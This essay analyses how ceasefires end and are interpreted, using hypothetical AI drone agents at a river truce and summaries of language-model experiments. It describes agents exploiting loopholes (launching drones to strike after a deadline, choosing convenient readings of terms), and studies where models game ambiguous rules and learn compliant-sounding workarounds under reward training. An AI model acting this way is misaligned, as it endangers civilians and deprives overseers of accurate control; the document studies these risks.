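The simplest way for a ceasefire to end is to expire at a set time. The truce that let civilians leave Oleshky in 2026 expired on 1 November at 22:59 Kyiv time, a minute before midnight in Moscow. Neither side had reported a violation, according to UA.News' *Six-day ceasefire in Oleshky ends without extension*.

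An agent that has lost contact could misjudge even a ceasefire with a fixed end date. If a drone unit in Lebanon had been programmed with the original ten-day limit of the April 2026 truce and had no link to headquarters, it would have resumed fighting during the three-week extension.

Other truces end with an event. On 21 April 2026 Trump extended the truce with Iran until Iran had submitted a proposal and "discussions are concluded", as Axios' *Trump extends Iran ceasefire, citing "fractured" Iranian government* (2026) reports. Nobody can program that condition as a fixed end time. Iran called the extension meaningless and said that the American naval blockade already violated the deal, according to Michigan Public's *Trump announces a 3-week extension of the Israel-Lebanon ceasefire* (2026). Within days each side had seized ships.

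Many truces have no set duration. The traditional rules for these are in the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907. Article 36 lets either side "resume operations at any time", provided it warns the enemy as the terms require. Under Article 40, a "serious violation" by one side lets the other denounce the truce and, in urgent cases, start fighting again immediately. The Lieber Institute analysis of the Israel–Hezbollah ceasefire equates a serious violation with a material breach of a treaty, meaning a breach of something essential to the treaty's purpose. Any significant offensive use of force would qualify.

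Scholars disagree about whether a side may end an open-ended truce when the enemy has kept to it. Konchak describes two established views in an article for the Lieber Institute and rejects both. Yoram Dinstein held that the war legally continues during a truce, so either side may resume fighting at will after giving notice. Christopher Greenwood argues that an open-ended general ceasefire is a step towards a permanent end to the fighting, so the ordinary ban on force applies again and a state may fight only in self-defence.

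Konchak argues against Dinstein that Article 36 assumes a truce with agreed terms for giving warning, which modern ceasefires tend to lack. He adds that a promise to stop attacking indefinitely would mean little if either side could cancel it at will. Against Greenwood, he argues that peacetime law can't return while the armed conflict continues. In his view, each side has to keep the truce for as long as the other does, but a serious violation by one can release the other, even if the violation is not an armed attack.

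If the eastern army has kept the river truce for three months and the western government wants to resume the war, Dinstein would allow it to do so after a warning, while Greenwood and Konchak would not. If the truce bans reinforcements and the eastern army secretly brings in a brigade, Greenwood would still require an armed attack before the western army could fight. Konchak thinks that breaking such a term could arguably be serious enough to end the truce.

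Konchak's good-faith argument is stronger than his reading of Article 36, because the lack of a warning procedure in a truce could equally mean that any reasonable warning will do. He also admits that state practice is limited. His main examples are the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, when the United States judged the Egyptian and Syrian attack by the terms of the 1967 ceasefire, and the long dispute over Iraq. Members of the American-led coalition used force against Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because it had not met the disarmament terms of its 1991 ceasefire. Konchak argues that by 2003 the real controversy was over who had the authority to declare a serious violation. The UN's legal counsel had assigned that decision to the Security Council, not to individual coalition members.

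### What an agent would have to judge

The most convenient reading for an agent whose mission the truce restricts is that the truce is over, because that removes every restriction at once. Suppose a rocket lands in the western town in the third week. Before treating the truce as finished, the agent would have to establish that the eastern army fired the rocket, that the launch was deliberate, and that it was serious enough to justify denouncing the truce. If the agent answers each question correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 73% of the time.

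The agent would then have to know whether its government wanted to end the truce. Article 40 lets the injured side denounce the truce, but governments often choose not to. In June 2025 Israel accused Iran of firing three missiles after the truce began, destroyed one radar, and then held back after Netanyahu spoke to Trump. A year later, during another truce, Iran fired nearly 30 ballistic missiles at Israel in a much larger exchange, and both countries again pulled back, according to Michigan Public's *After trading missile fire, Israel and Iran pull back — for now* (2026). Negotiators tolerate some breaches to allow for accidents and misunderstandings, according to ABC News' *In Mideast and around the world, everyone's talking 'ceasefire.'* (2026). An agent that treated every serious violation as the end of the truce could have restarted a war that both governments had decided to stop.

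The agent loses little by leaving this decision to people. Clause 2 still lets it defend the town while an attack is under way, so the urgent part of the job doesn't depend on whether the truce has ended. The offensive strikes have to wait, and the government decides whether to resume them.

### A weapon in the air at midnight

A loitering weapon is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose the western agent launches one at 23:35, 25 minutes before the truce, and it can fly for 40 minutes. At 23:45, jamming cuts its link. Unless someone has set its permission to strike to expire at midnight, it can keep searching for targets until 00:15, 15 minutes into the truce, and no one can recall it. Its operators may never learn why it selected its target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that when a mission is jammed, no one can verify what the drone detected,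 even after the strike.

The risk from one such drone is modest. Say it has a 5% chance each minute of finding something to attack. The chance that it is still circling at midnight and then strikes before its battery runs out is

0.95²⁵ × (1 − 0.95¹⁵) ≈ 0.15

If one drone in five loses its link, and the operators recall all the others in time, each launch has about a 3% chance of causing a strike during the truce. An army that launches 30 of them at 23:35 has about a 60% chance of at least one strike. If a single jammer cut off either all 30 or none, the chance would fall to about 20%, but if it did cut them off, the army could expect four or five strikes.

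The operators can prevent this by subtracting the drone's endurance from the ceasefire's start time. If the ceasefire starts at midnight, a drone with 40 minutes' endurance that might lose its link should take off no later than 23:20.

Crewed aircraft should be easier to stop, though the radar strike of June 2025 raises some doubt. The All Israel News live blog (2025) relayed a report that Trump had been told the planes were already striking and could not be recalled. At 13:55 Israeli time, the blog logged Trump's demand to bring the pilots home, and at 14:39 it logged the explosions. Pilots can be reached by radio, so if the report is right, the claim that they could not be recalled may have meant that Israel had decided to go ahead.

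A lost link is an engineering failure if the agent launched the drone for an ordinary reason and nobody had planned for the jamming. The agent might instead launch at 23:35 because the deadline is near and its chance to strike is about to end. That is not a breach if the drone strikes or returns before midnight. But if the agent expects to lose the link and is counting on the extra minutes after midnight, it is exploiting a loophole.

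The operators can investigate why the agent launched a 40-minute drone at 23:35 by rerunning the evening in simulation. They could move the truce from midnight to 6 a.m. and see whether the agent waits until 5:35, which would mean it launched because of the deadline, or still launches at 23:35 for some other reason, perhaps because a camera had just spotted a launcher. They could then put the truce back to midnight and offer the agent a second drone that is just as good but can fly for only 20 minutes. An agent that wants to hit the launcher before the truce has no use for the longer flight time. If it picks the 40-minute drone only when midnight is close and the east bank is jammed, it was probably planning to use the 15 minutes of flight time left after midnight.

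## How ceasefire texts and rules of engagement handle doubt for human forces

A longer document would have prevented much of the trouble at the river. A map, a definition of "offensive operations" and somebody to settle disputes would have left the western agent less room to choose a reading. The negotiators had a week and produced three clauses. Real negotiators often write similarly short texts, and many of them leave terms out deliberately.

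### Why negotiators leave terms vague

Precise wording can prevent a deal. If two armies both claim a hill, a text that awards it to one gives the other a reason to walk out, whereas "the parties shall respect existing positions" may let both sign. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. Joel Singer, a lawyer who negotiated for Israel in the 1990s, describes how it arises in talks between Israel and its Arab neighbours, according to Law for Palestine's summary of his paper. The negotiators first resolve differences that are only about language, then compromise on substance in words that mean the same to both sides. On the few issues where neither side will move, they sometimes adopt a text so ambiguous that both can accept it.

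If Singer is right, vague terms tend to mark the places where the talks got stuck. Fighting may well restart over the same issues.

*Peace in the Middle East* (Sachs, 2025) gives the best-known example of ambiguous wording, UN Security Council Resolution 242, which followed the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. The English version requires Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version has "des territoires", or "from the territories". Arab states read the resolution as requiring withdrawal from all of the land, and Israel read it as leaving the amount to be negotiated.

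Sachs also describes the reverse case, in which the text is fairly clear and the consent is vague. Israel and Hamas both said they accepted the US plan for Gaza released on 29 September 2025. In its reply, Hamas did not mention giving up its weapons, and it insisted on a Palestinian administration instead of the international one in the plan. An agent that had read only the plan and the word "accepted" would have greatly overestimated how much the two sides agreed on.

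Even a document's title can be a political choice. Clayton, Mason and colleagues (2025) recall in *Ceasefires* that the Security Council debated in 2023 whether a resolution on Gaza should refer to a ceasefire, a truce or a humanitarian pause. The diplomats were more concerned with finding a word that governments would accept than with describing the arrangement correctly.

Some double meanings come from haste or bad faith at the signing. Sudan's government and two rebel movements signed a ceasefire for Darfur in N'Djamena in 2004. The agreement existed in two versions, and only one required the rebels to gather their forces at identified sites. Each side could follow its own version and still accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

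### Whether precise agreements last longer

Several researchers think vagueness does more harm than negotiators admit. Foday-Musa (2026) argues in *Ambiguous Provisions of Peace Agreements* that it hinders implementation and helps spoilers, people who want the agreement to fail. Miranda Melcher, who studied the peace processes in Angola and Mozambique, argues that details as small as the translation of a word between French and English have delayed peace or helped restart a war.

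Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, has done the best-known statistical work on the question. Her book *Peace Time* (Fortna, 2018; first published in 2004) examines 48 ceasefires between states from 1946 to 1997. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance at each point in time that a peace that has lasted so far will break down. She also controlled for other factors that affect that chance, such as how deadly the war was, how evenly matched the sides were and whether one had won decisively.

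Stronger agreements lasted longer. The measures that helped included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers, and joint commissions in which the two sides settle disputes. In a January 2025 article for Good Authority, Fortna writes that peacekeeping can reduce the risk of another war by 80%. If a truce without peacekeepers had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, that reduction would cut the yearly chance to 2% and the five-year risk from about 41% to about 10%.

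Strong agreements may not cause lasting peace. Two governments that have really decided to stop fighting will also be willing to draw maps and set up commissions, so strong agreements and lasting peace would go together even if the agreements had no effect. Fortna's controls address part of this problem. She also finds that states put more effort into an agreement where peace is hardest to keep, which would make strong agreements look less effective than they are.

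Her results are limited evidence about the effect of wording. A demilitarised zone needs a precise boundary, but it also moves the soldiers apart, which could explain its whole effect. Peacekeepers and guarantees are not matters of wording. The sample is small, ends in the 1990s, and leaves out civil wars.

Studies of civil wars reach roughly the same conclusion. *Intrastate peace agreements and the durability of peace*, which covers 1946 to 2010, finds that peace lasts longer when the whole agreement is well designed. Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, examined 50 ceasefires from 1989 to 2008 and found more violations of those with more clauses that let the parties relax or renegotiate terms. Park argues that flexibility suits trade partners, who can survive a broken promise and retaliate later, whereas a rebel army that has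 handed in its weapons may not survive one.

Flexible terms can still be clear, as in "The parties shall redraw the line on 1 June." Flexible terms also weren't assigned at random, so the least trusting parties may have asked for more of them.

All of this research also covers only signed agreements, so it can't count the deals that precise wording prevented. Suppose negotiators who insist on a precise text get it signed 30% of the time, and 80% of those truces hold. Negotiators who accept a vague text get it signed 80% of the time, but only 40% hold. The precise approach produces a lasting truce in 24% of attempts and the vague one in 32%, even though each precise truce is twice as likely to hold. Trying the precise text first and falling back on the vague one would succeed about 46% of the time if the first failure didn't harm the second attempt, but there may be no time for two attempts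 when people are dying every day.

### Definitions, maps and lists

The military annex to the 1995 Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia, shows how explicit drafters can be when the parties allow it. OHR, the international office that oversees the settlement, publishes the annex as *Agreement on the Military Aspects of the Peace Settlement*. It requires the Bosnian armies to refrain from offensive operations "of any type" and defines an offensive operation as an action that "includes projecting forces or fire forward of a Party's own lines".

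This definition depends on geography, so nobody has to judge a commander's purpose. An agent with an accurate map could apply most of it. The annex also bans reconnaissance ahead of a force's own positions unless IFOR, the NATO-led force sent to Bosnia, approves it. Here is how the two texts would treat the same acts at the river, assuming the west bank is the western army's line.

| Act by the western army | The three river clauses | Dayton's wording |
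|---|---|---|
| Strike on an eastern crew about to fire | Self-defence | Banned |
| Strike on an eastern rocket store | Disputed | Banned |
| Strike in reply to a rocket that has landed | Disputed | Banned; report it to the commission |
| Surveillance drone over the east bank | Not mentioned | Banned without IFOR's approval |
| New mines on the west bank | Not mentioned | Banned |
| New trench on the west bank | Not mentioned | Arguable, since it may be a "protective obstacle" |

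The annex articles in the top row of the table are clear, but they give the Bosnian armies no self-defence exception. The armies must avoid counter-attacks even after a violation. A lawyer might argue that the inherent right of self-defence still applies, but an agent built by copying the annex would not try to stop the launcher from firing. The Bosnian parties could accept such terms because tens of thousands of foreign troops were arriving to stop attacks for them, whereas the river armies have no outside force to protect them.

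The annex is just as exact about places. It gives grid coordinates for two road routes to Gorazde, a town almost cut off by Serb-held land, and names the map series they refer to. It also states that the agreed maps define the ceasefire line, not the physical markers, which a farmer or soldier could move. The UN handbook on mediation recommends defining zones by ground features that people can easily identify, which suits soldiers well. An agent with satellite positioning would probably do better with coordinates, so a truce that binds both soldiers and agents should include both kinds of description and state which prevails.

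Numerical thresholds can remove vagueness but encourage workarounds. Under the Dayton annex, "heavy weapons" include all tanks, all artillery of 75 mm and above, and all mortars of 81 mm and above. A 60 mm mortar is therefore not a heavy weapon, so an army that wanted to keep firepower near the line could legally bring 60 mm mortars. An AI agent searching for permitted actions would find this option within seconds.

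Lists of banned acts have a similar weakness, because the longer the list, the more natural it seems to conclude that a missing act is allowed. The model clauses in the *Peace Agreement Draft Language Guide* from PILPG, a group of lawyers who advise parties to peace talks, list acts ranging from attacks and mine-laying to espionage and hostile propaganda. Drafters can prevent that conclusion by starting with a general ban and adding the list as examples. The Dayton annex does this by first banning offensive operations in general, then setting out more detailed duties after the words "in particular".

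Drafters also have to decide whom the terms bind. The 1999 Kumanovo agreement, which required Yugoslav and Serbian forces to leave Kosovo, counts border police, riot police, intelligence services and armed civilian groups among the "FRY Forces" (those of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia). PILPG warns that loose wording about who controls which forces lets a party deny responsibility for a breach. An army that sends an AI agent across an agreed line might similarly blame the manufacturer, which would be harder if the terms explicitly mentioned uncrewed systems.

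### Who decides what the words mean

No definition covers every case, so strong agreements also set up a body to settle disputes. In a joint commission, officers from both sides meet regularly, often chaired by an outsider. PILPG's model mandate for such a commission covers disputes over interpretation. Fortna argues that these bodies help because they give each side a way to respond to an apparent breach without shooting. If one side launches a rocket by mistake, it needs a way to explain the mistake before the other side fires back.

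The Global Observatory's *Achieving a Genuine Ceasefire in Gaza* (2025) describes Sudan's unusually thorough ceasefire provisions of 2005, which ran to more than 15 pages and gave eleven functions to a political commission and sixteen to a military committee beneath it. Laurie Nathan, who wrote the article and helped mediate for the African Union in Darfur, contrasts them with the 2025 Gaza plan, which had no joint commission. In October 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that an Israeli drone strike in central Gaza had not violated the ceasefire. Nathan thinks this contradicted the plan's suspension of "all military operations". When an agreement doesn't say who interprets it, the strongest government involved may decide what it means.

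Two Balkan agreements name who decides what the text means. Under Article XII of the Dayton annex, the IFOR commander is "the final authority in theatre regarding interpretation of this agreement". Article V of the Kumanovo agreement (UNMIK's *Military Technical Agreement*) makes the commander of KFOR, the NATO-led force in Kosovo, "the final authority regarding interpretation of this Agreement", and the commander's determinations bind "all Parties and persons".

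These clauses resolve doubts that better drafting cannot. A Serbian colonel who was unsure whether a fuel depot counted as part of his forces could ask the KFOR commander instead of working out what the negotiators had intended, and the commander's answer was correct by definition. This would be close to ideal for an AI agent if it could reach the commander and the commander had time to reply.

But KFOR, the interpreter in Kosovo, had itself signed the agreement, so one party had the final say on what both had promised, and the text provides no appeal. NATO obtained that clause after eleven weeks of bombing. Armies that have fought to a draw will often need a final interpreter most, but they are unlikely to give either commander such power and may not trust the same outsider.

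The two agreements also define the enforcers' powers in vague terms. Each commander may order the removal of forces that pose a "potential threat", so in Bosnia the supervising force could act on a judgement about what might happen, even though the armies it supervised had to obey a line on a map.

### What good faith adds

If no one is appointed to interpret a ceasefire, the parties must rely on general law. Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms, in their context and in the light of its "object and purpose". If that leaves the meaning obscure or leads to an absurd result, Article 32 allows them to consider the negotiating record and the circumstances of the agreement. The Convention covers written treaties between states, so it does not directly govern a truce with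 a rebel group, although lawyers often use its method to interpret one.

Interpretation therefore starts with the ordinary meaning of the words but does not end there. An army that knew everyone expected a truce at midnight could not in good faith use a misprinted time zone to justify fighting for another hour. Israel likewise could not have relied in good faith on the noon reading of President Trump's June 2025 post, because everyone involved, including Israel, treated the truce as already in force.

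Konchak's article for the Lieber Institute cites the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* for the rule that parties must carry out their ceasefire obligations in good faith. A party that exploits a loophole breaks this rule even if the ceasefire's wording allows what it did.

The rule helps much less when two honest readings remain. In a dispute over the strike on the half-assembled launcher, a lawyer for the western army could point in good faith to clause 2 and to the town that the rockets would have hit. A lawyer for the eastern army could answer, also in good faith, that a truce exists to stop the shooting and that firing first on the opening night defeats its purpose. No court is available at twenty past midnight to choose between them, though one might eventually do so.

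### From terms to orders

A sergeant on the river bank follows rules of engagement rather than consulting the Vienna Convention, usually after a briefing and with a short version on a card. Two documents show how armed forces write these rules. The US Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005 and which are partly public, apply to American forces by default. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009), from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Italy, lists rules that any country can permit, forbid or adapt.

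During a war, a competent authority can declare the enemy's forces hostile. American troops may then attack them on sight, even if they are asleep or driving away. A ceasefire order normally withdraws that permission, so soldiers may fire at someone only because of what that person does, and no longer because the person belongs to the enemy's forces. An AI agent's target list would need the same change. If its operators left "eastern rocket crew" on the list and added a sentence about the truce, they would give the agent two incompatible tests for deciding whether it may attack.

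Under the new test, the soldier needs a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent. The American rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against other people and property that those forces have orders to protect. The definition also covers force used directly to impede the forces' mission. This could matter a great deal for an agent, because more actions can impede a broader mission. If the agent's job is to watch the east bank, shooting down its camera drone is a hostile act even though nobody is on board.

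Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Under the US rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate" or "instantaneous", and a unit at any level may decide whether a threat is imminent from the facts it has at the time. The rationale is that the last good chance to stop an attack may come hours before it. For example, a launcher that leaves its depot at noon may be impossible to find by the time it fires at dusk. But the definition sets no time limit, so an officer has to decide how early is too early. At its broadest, the definition comes close to the right Israel claimed in Lebanon to act against "planned" attacks.

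The Sanremo handbook lists behaviour that may show hostile intent, depending on the circumstances. Its examples include aiming weapons, moving close enough to use them, lighting up a target with radar or a laser, and passing on targeting information. A programmer could write detectors for most of these. Judging the circumstances would be much harder to program, and an agent that couldn't do it would treat an eastern soldier cleaning a gun as an attacker.

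Necessity and proportionality then limit the response. Under the American rules, the necessity requirement is met once a force commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. Proportionality allows enough force to respond decisively, even if that is more than the attacker used, but the nature, duration and scope of the response must not exceed what the situation requires. This differs from the proportionality test for attacks in war, which compares expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. An agent that confused the two could conclude that it may destroy a battalion in response to a single shot because no civilians were nearby.

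The US rules also call for a warning when time and circumstances permit, which gives the other side a chance to stop or withdraw. A warning can also help distinguish attackers from harmless drivers. The low-threshold detector at the river raised about 9.5 correct alarms and 200 false ones. Suppose the agent warns every truck it flags, by loudspeaker or by a flight along its own bank. If 90% of harmless drivers turn back and 80% of attackers carry on, 7.6 attackers and 20 harmless trucks remain, so the share of real attacks rises from 4.5% to about 28%.

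That is a large improvement, but striking every truck that ignored the warning would still mostly kill innocent drivers. The Sanremo handbook treats failure to respond to a warning as a possible sign of hostile intent, which is sensible as long as nobody treats it as proof. Drivers may not hear a loudspeaker or understand the language, or they may accelerate because they are frightened. American soldiers in Iraq killed civilians at checkpoints after misunderstandings of this kind.

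Commanders also deal with doubt by keeping some permissions for themselves. A platoon might be free to return rifle fire but need a brigade commander's approval for artillery and a general's for any strike across the river. Senior officers are more likely to know that the two governments are meeting in the morning, though they aren't necessarily better judges of whether a launcher is about to fire. The US rules require the Secretary of Defense's approval for a few measures but are otherwise mostly permissive, so by default a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted.

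When the rules are unclear, the Sanremo handbook makes commanders responsible for seeking clarification, and it provides standard message formats for requesting, authorising and carrying out a change to the rules. Asking for clarification does not suspend self-defence. Under the US rules, unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units, so an American force would apply a self-defence exception even if the truce text contained none.

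### Rumaila, 2 March 1991

People with these rules can still interpret an exception very broadly. President George H.W. Bush halted offensive operations against Iraq on 28 February 1991, and American and Iraqi generals were due to meet on 3 March to settle the terms. On 2 March, a column of retreating Iraqi vehicles, including Republican Guard tanks, was driving north near the Rumaila oil field, west of Basra. Its route passed close to the US 24th Infantry Division, commanded by Major General Barry McCaffrey.

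American scouts reported that Iraqis had fired on them. McCaffrey ordered an attack, and for several hours his division hit the column with helicopters, artillery and tanks. It destroyed hundreds of vehicles, and no American died. McCaffrey justified the attack as self-defence, saying that the Iraqis had fired first and that a large armoured force was still within range of his soldiers.

An anonymous letter later that year accused McCaffrey of war crimes. The Army investigated and cleared him. In May 2000 the journalist Seymour Hersh revived the dispute in *Overwhelming Force*, an article for *The New Yorker*. Officers and soldiers told him that there had been little Iraqi fire, or perhaps none, and that many of the tanks were travelling with their guns facing backwards. Ronald Griffith, who had commanded another American division in the war, told Hersh that McCaffrey had made a battle out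 of something that was not one. Hersh also reported that the division had moved towards the Iraqi route after the halt. McCaffrey rejected the article, and the Army stood by its findings.

The first shots remain in dispute, though the official investigation supports McCaffrey. If the Army's account is right, a few Iraqis committed a hostile act and the division was entitled to respond. It is harder to decide who else had shown hostile intent. McCaffrey treated the column as one force, so fire from one part made the rest a legitimate target in his view. Had he judged each vehicle separately, most would have counted as retreating. The river agent faced the same choice when it divided the east bank into grid squares. Neither the truce nor the word "self-defence" determines how large a group or area to judge as one.

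Several motives fit the evidence. McCaffrey may have sincerely feared for his troops. He may also have wanted to destroy a Republican Guard division that was about to escape, and that wish could have made the threat look larger to him. Nobody can test whether he would have seen the same threat if his division had not wanted to attack. Investigators had to rely on radio logs, memories, and witnesses with careers to protect.

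### What the rules assume about a soldier

Truces and rules of engagement leave a lot out because their drafters expect human readers to fill the gaps, first from shared background. In Korea, for example, the armies stopped at 10 p.m. without counting the minutes from the signatures. A language model has read far more law and military history than any sergeant, so it may understand "hostile intent" quite well in general. But it may not know that the colonel said at supper that headquarters wants no trouble this week, because nobody typed that in.

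Ceasefire texts and rules of engagement also depend on soldiers' fear of punishment, which an agent lacks. This difference is smaller in practice because armies seldom punish a commander who plausibly claims self-defence. The people who deploy an agent can still face a court, but it may be easier for them to say they did not foresee the agent's interpretation than it would have been for McCaffrey to disown his own order.

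Reluctance to kill gives a soldier another reason to hold back when the rules are unclear. Nobody really knows how strong this reluctance is. The American military historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed in 1947 that at most a quarter of riflemen fired their weapons in battle, but later historians found no sign that he had collected the data. Even a weak reluctance would matter under a truce, because a small hesitation decides the outcome in doubtful cases. An AI agent hesitates only if its training or instructions make it do so.

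Frightened soldiers at a checkpoint shoot early, and an agent may do better. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could hold their fire longer than people because they do not need to protect themselves. An army could order its drones never to fire in their own defence, or to wait until somebody had shot at them, and would risk only the drones. Such orders would not help when a launcher is aimed at a town, because waiting would endanger civilians.

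Rules of engagement also assume that the person in doubt has time to ask, or will at least ask seldom. An agent can write a clear query in seconds, and embarrassment doesn't deter it, but the officer who answers may not keep up. An officer who needs three minutes to consider each query can answer 20 an hour. An agent running 30 drones might send 60, so the backlog would grow by 40 an hour. The officer will then start approving requests without reading them, or the agent will have to choose between holding fire while it waits, which leaves the town at risk, and firing without an answer, which makes the query pointless.

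The biggest difference between soldiers and AI agents may be that soldiers disagree with one another about what a rule means. Suppose 1,000 soldiers have the same unclear rule, and each independently has a 1% chance of misreading it on any night. Their army can expect about ten scattered incidents a night, which a joint commission might explain as accidents. If 1,000 copies of one agent had the same orders and the same 1% chance, they would all misread the rule together on about one night in a hundred, and the eastern army would see 1,000 strikes along the whole front. There would be no breaches on the other nights, so the average would be the same, but no commission could explain 1,000 strikes in one night as accidents. The operators could correct every copy the next morning with one new instruction, but the truce might have collapsed by then.

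## What experiments with language models show

At least one published experiment gives AI agents invented ceasefire terms. Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, had 15 language models play each other in 54 matches of a two-player war game. Each player tries to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb, and either can propose a partial ceasefire. If the other accepts, neither may attack for three turns, but both may still launch the bomb if they pay extra.

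The terms are clear, though, and the game software rejects any attack that would break them, so a model could not act on a convenient interpretation. The evidence about unclear terms is therefore indirect and comes from experiments on loopholes, legal rules, goals that conflict with avoiding harm, and simulated wars.

The models in Ricci's game proposed 46 ceasefires and accepted three. Ricci suggests that they refused the rest because a ceasefire could let an opponent finish its bomb without interference from tanks. But every model's prompt opened with an instruction to destroy the enemy base, so a model that predicted a win had little reason to stop. The models also rejected 13 of the 14 peace offers, each of which would have ended the match in a draw.

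Ricci's rules show how an exception can shape a truce even if nobody uses it. Launching the bomb takes 25 units of uranium, or 31 during a ceasefire. A player who mines both the deposit on its own side and the shared one in the middle earns two units a turn, so earning the extra six takes three turns, which is the full length of the truce. A player who has just reached 25 therefore gains nothing by trying to launch before the truce ends. A player who starts the truce with 20 units would end it with 26, enough to launch, and its mines would have been safe from tanks throughout.

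### Acting on the convenient meaning

The closest evidence about unclear wording comes from the loophole tests by Choi and colleagues, which covered three kinds of ambiguity. In the first, a model has a stock of objects such as gold rings and is told to keep as many as it can while complying with a user's requests. When the user asks for "some", the model could defy the request by giving none, or it could give just one, which fits the word but ignores what the user almost certainly wanted.

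Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, gave exactly one object in about two-thirds of trials (318 of 480). When the researchers asked it separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it answered correctly every time. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash also exploited the loophole. The Qwen 2.5 models, the versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to give more than one object.

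The second kind of ambiguity depends on how the reader groups "and" and "or". In one card game, a card earns 10 points if it is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has the letter H. Any other card earns 90. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a black, heart-shaped card with an H. It first worked out that the H alone meant 10 points. Then it looked for another valid reading, decided that a card also had to be diamond-shaped to earn 10, and claimed 90.

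The third kind came from 36 short stories that other researchers had written. In one, a worker asked to put "some paper" in a printer can add a single sheet. Models that exploited "some" in the first test tended to choose loopholes in these stories too.

Claude didn't exploit the ambiguity of "some", but it exploited loopholes in the card rules more than the other two closed models did, though far less than it could have. A model that passes one loophole test may therefore fail another. Truce terms can be ambiguous in several ways at once. For example, a ban on attacking "ports and airfields used by civilians" could protect all ports or only those that civilians use. Operators would learn little about how an agent would read that ban by testing it on words like "some".

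The models that exploited "some" also did so regardless of what was at stake. Choi and colleagues varied the stock from 10 objects to 10,000 and the objects from paper clips to sports cars, and these models still gave away one. In the stories, it made no consistent difference whether the request came from a boss or a subordinate. These results fit poorly with the decision model, in which an agent weighs the mission's gain against an expected penalty and so should exploit more when it has more to gain. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each test was a single exchange with no punishment afterwards. But if the behaviour is a fixed habit, better monitoring at the river would deter it less than the decision model predicts, though simple tests would easily detect it.

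These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some newer ones show the opposite tendency. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. In its test cases with a justified exception, Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered whether something undermined the rule in about 82% of its answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 45%.

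Refusing to help someone else dodge a rule is different from obeying a rule that blocks one's own mission, so a model could do both. But an agent that overlooks exceptions would also be dangerous at the river. It might treat clause 1 as a ban on all force, despite the self-defence exception in clause 2, and do nothing while the eastern crew fired at the town.

### Rules of law

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the stronger models in Choi and colleagues' tax test, each applied an unambiguous law correctly more than 99% of the time. When the law was ambiguous, the larger models leaned towards whichever reading gave the lower tax.

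The models' answers about intent make it less clear that this was loophole exploitation. When asked whether the government would prefer the client to pay more or less, many answered "less". Some cited the Laffer curve, the idea that a high enough tax rate can reduce total revenue, to argue that the convenient reading was also the intended one.

Those judgements also varied between sizes of the same model. Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters picked the higher payment as what the government wanted about 73% of the time, while the 72-billion version picked it about 4% of the time. An army that replaced its agent's model with a larger one could get the opposite interpretation of a rule's purpose, even if both versions apply clear rules equally well.

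A river agent could reason about the truce in the same way. It might argue that a rocket landing in the town would end the truce, so destroying the launcher first serves the truce's purpose. The argument is reasonable enough that some commanders would accept it. But it also lets the mission continue, and an agent that believed it would sincerely report that it had followed the intended reading.

A single model can also interpret the same terms differently on different readings. This creates a risk that an agent will reread the terms until one answer allows a strike, much as an agent can search through many possible actions until it finds one that seems to be allowed.

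Models can know the rules of war well and still have this problem. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 prompts drawn from the US law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations, and found that some models followed these rules much better than others. In *WARBENCH* (2026), which measured how well models complied with the law of war in military decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0% and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5%. The small models designed to run on local devices scored far lower, with Llama-3.2-3B at 31.0%.

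The weak results for small models matter because a jammed drone can use only the software it carries. A large model at headquarters might interpret the truce correctly, but if the drone loses contact with it, a much weaker model has to handle whatever happens next. Even the high scores come mostly from tests of rules whose meaning is settled. A model that never bombs a hospital may still choose a convenient interpretation of "offensive operations", a term that lists of protected sites don't define.

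### What training for results does

The models in the loophole tests got their goals from a prompt. Liu and colleagues instead looked at what happens when training rewards results. They built 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two reproduced real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes, 20 contained planted loopholes, and 20 retold those planted cases in fictional worlds.

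The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans in ordinary language. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, worked out which actions each plan involved and scored the result. The first model had no instruction to look for loopholes. Across the 32 historical systems, it found 61.25% of the loopholes that regulators later closed, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a real fix. Four other open models found between 46% and 52% of the loopholes.

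In an airline example, a model asked to get a traveller to a destination cheaply suggested buying a cheaper ticket to a city beyond it and getting off at the stopover. It also advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would travel on to the final city, and leaving frequent-flyer accounts off the booking. A single plan conflicted with nine of the ten restrictions listed in the historical record.

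Whenever the model succeeded with a loophole, the simulation added a rule to close it. In five systems that the researchers ran for 100 rounds instead of 10, the best scores levelled off early, but the model kept finding loopholes. Its later plans often used the same underlying trick but sounded more compliant, because many of the new rules targeted only the plan's visible form.

A commander who corrects an agent one incident at a time could have the same trouble. After the launcher strike, the commander might add the rule "no drone crosses the river". An agent still rewarded for preventing rocket fire could then hit the next launcher with artillery from the west bank. Harsher penalties might not help much. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes.

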